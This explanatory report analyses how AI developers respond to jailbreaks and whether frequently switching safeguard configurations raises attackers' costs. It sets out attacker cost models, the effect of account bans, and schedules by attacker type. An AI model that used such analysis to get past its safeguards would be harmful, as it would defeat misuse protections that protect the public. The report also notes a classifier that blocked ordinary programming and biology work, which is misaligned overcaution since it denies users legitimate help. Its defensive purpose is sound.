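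Anthropic is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and plans to begin work on the most severe ones as soon as it has confirmed them. Its draft severity scale is based on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for ease of access. The draft also allows a higher rating when no repair is possible in the near term, so some jailbreaks may stay open however quickly the developer responds.

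### Stopping attackers before they succeed

Monitoring can also interrupt the search for a jailbreak. By the end of the 2025 tests on biological misuse, the UK institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. It expects that a real attacker would have been banned during the search, so times measured without bans may understate how long a real attacker would need.

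Suppose developing a jailbreak takes 1,000 attempts, and each has a 1 percent chance of getting the account banned. The attacker will lose about ten accounts on average before succeeding. A ban doesn't erase what the attacker has learned, so they can continue from a new account. Bans deter an attacker only if new accounts are expensive or hard to get, for example because the developer verifies identities.

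The developer can also change the safeguards only for suspicious users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it has flagged as potentially high risk. This switch depends on an account's behaviour rather than the time elapsed, and most legitimate users avoid the extra refusals.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025), a hypothetical developer hires testers to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. A quantitative model converts that effort into an estimate of how many people would still misuse the system. The developer keeps updating this estimate after release and acts if the risk rises.

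Suppose the time attackers are willing to spend on a jailbreak is exponentially distributed, with an average of 20 hours. Then 70 percent of them will persist long enough to find a jailbreak that takes 7 hours of work, but only 3 percent will if it takes 70 hours. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that takes five minutes to copy, nearly all of them can use it. The safety case therefore depends on how quickly the developer responds to a published jailbreak, as well as on how long the first attacker took to find it.

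### When switching raises the attacker's bill

Switching can still raise costs for an attacker who needs long-term access. With a full reset every day, an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to find a new jailbreak each day. At $58 per jailbreak, that would cost about $21,000 a year, and at $14,000 it would cost about $5.1 million. Weekly switching would reduce these totals to about $3,000 and $730,000. The defender gains most when each jailbreak is already expensive to find, because switching multiplies that cost.

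Switching also helps against people who only copy published jailbreaks. The institute's 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, and FAR.AI's testers found the building blocks of some successful attacks in public forums and code repositories. A change that stops the published jailbreaks would force copiers to wait for someone else to publish a new one or learn to find their own.

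### How switching can weaken the stack

The calculations so far assumed that every configuration is equally strong, which will rarely be true of a pool of variants. Suppose nine of ten configurations take 7 hours to break on average and one takes 10 minutes. Both attacks are memoryless, and the defender picks a configuration at random every hour. The first break then comes after 3.9 hours on average, compared with 7 hours for a defender who always uses one of the nine strong configurations.

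A developer can find the weak variants only by testing each one, and thorough testing is slow. The private companies' tests of GPT-5.6 lasted more than a month. If the developer had to test every new configuration this way, one at a time, it could switch only about ten times a year.

An update can also go wrong. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from checking how well the final set-up worked. More frequent updates would create more chances for such mistakes.

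Running an extra layer can take comparatively few resources. Anthropic estimates that one of its classifier systems adds about 1 percent to computing costs. The larger burden often falls on legitimate users. The classifier that repaired Fable 5 also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and the system passed each blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology classifier because it had been blocking too much legitimate work. Such a change could leave old jailbreaks working or make new ones easier to find, so the number of updates is a poor measure of how often a defense forces attackers to start over.

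### Schedules for different attackers

The useful schedule depends on what the attacker wants and already has.

| Attacker | Schedule that would matter | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies published jailbreaks | Repair within days of publication, plus weekly changes if few jailbreaks survive them | Large collections usually contain a survivor |
| One expert who wants one answer | About every 76 minutes for a 7-hour attack, or every 2 days for a 280-hour attack | Knowledge carries over between changes |
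| First of 100 attackers who share successes | About every 18 minutes or every 12 hours, for the same two attacks | Even a tenfold delay may be only hours |
| Needs access for weeks or months | Daily to weekly changes that break the current jailbreak | Little effect if new jailbreaks cost $58 |
| Has a downloaded copy of the model | None | The developer can't change that copy |

The intervals for one expert and for the group are the ones that multiply the time to a first break by ten.

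If experts can break a hosted model's safeguards within hours, no schedule a developer could realistically test would delay the first break much. Against slower attacks, changing the safeguards every day or two starts to help, but only if each change forces the attacker to start again. Longer intervals are useful mainly for disabling jailbreaks already in circulation, and a targeted repair often does that with less disruption to legitimate users.

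FAR.AI expects an attacker refused by one model to try several others, so the weakest available model largely determines how safe the public is. Changing Fable 5's safeguards daily would not stop an attacker who could get similar help from Grok 4.5 for $58.
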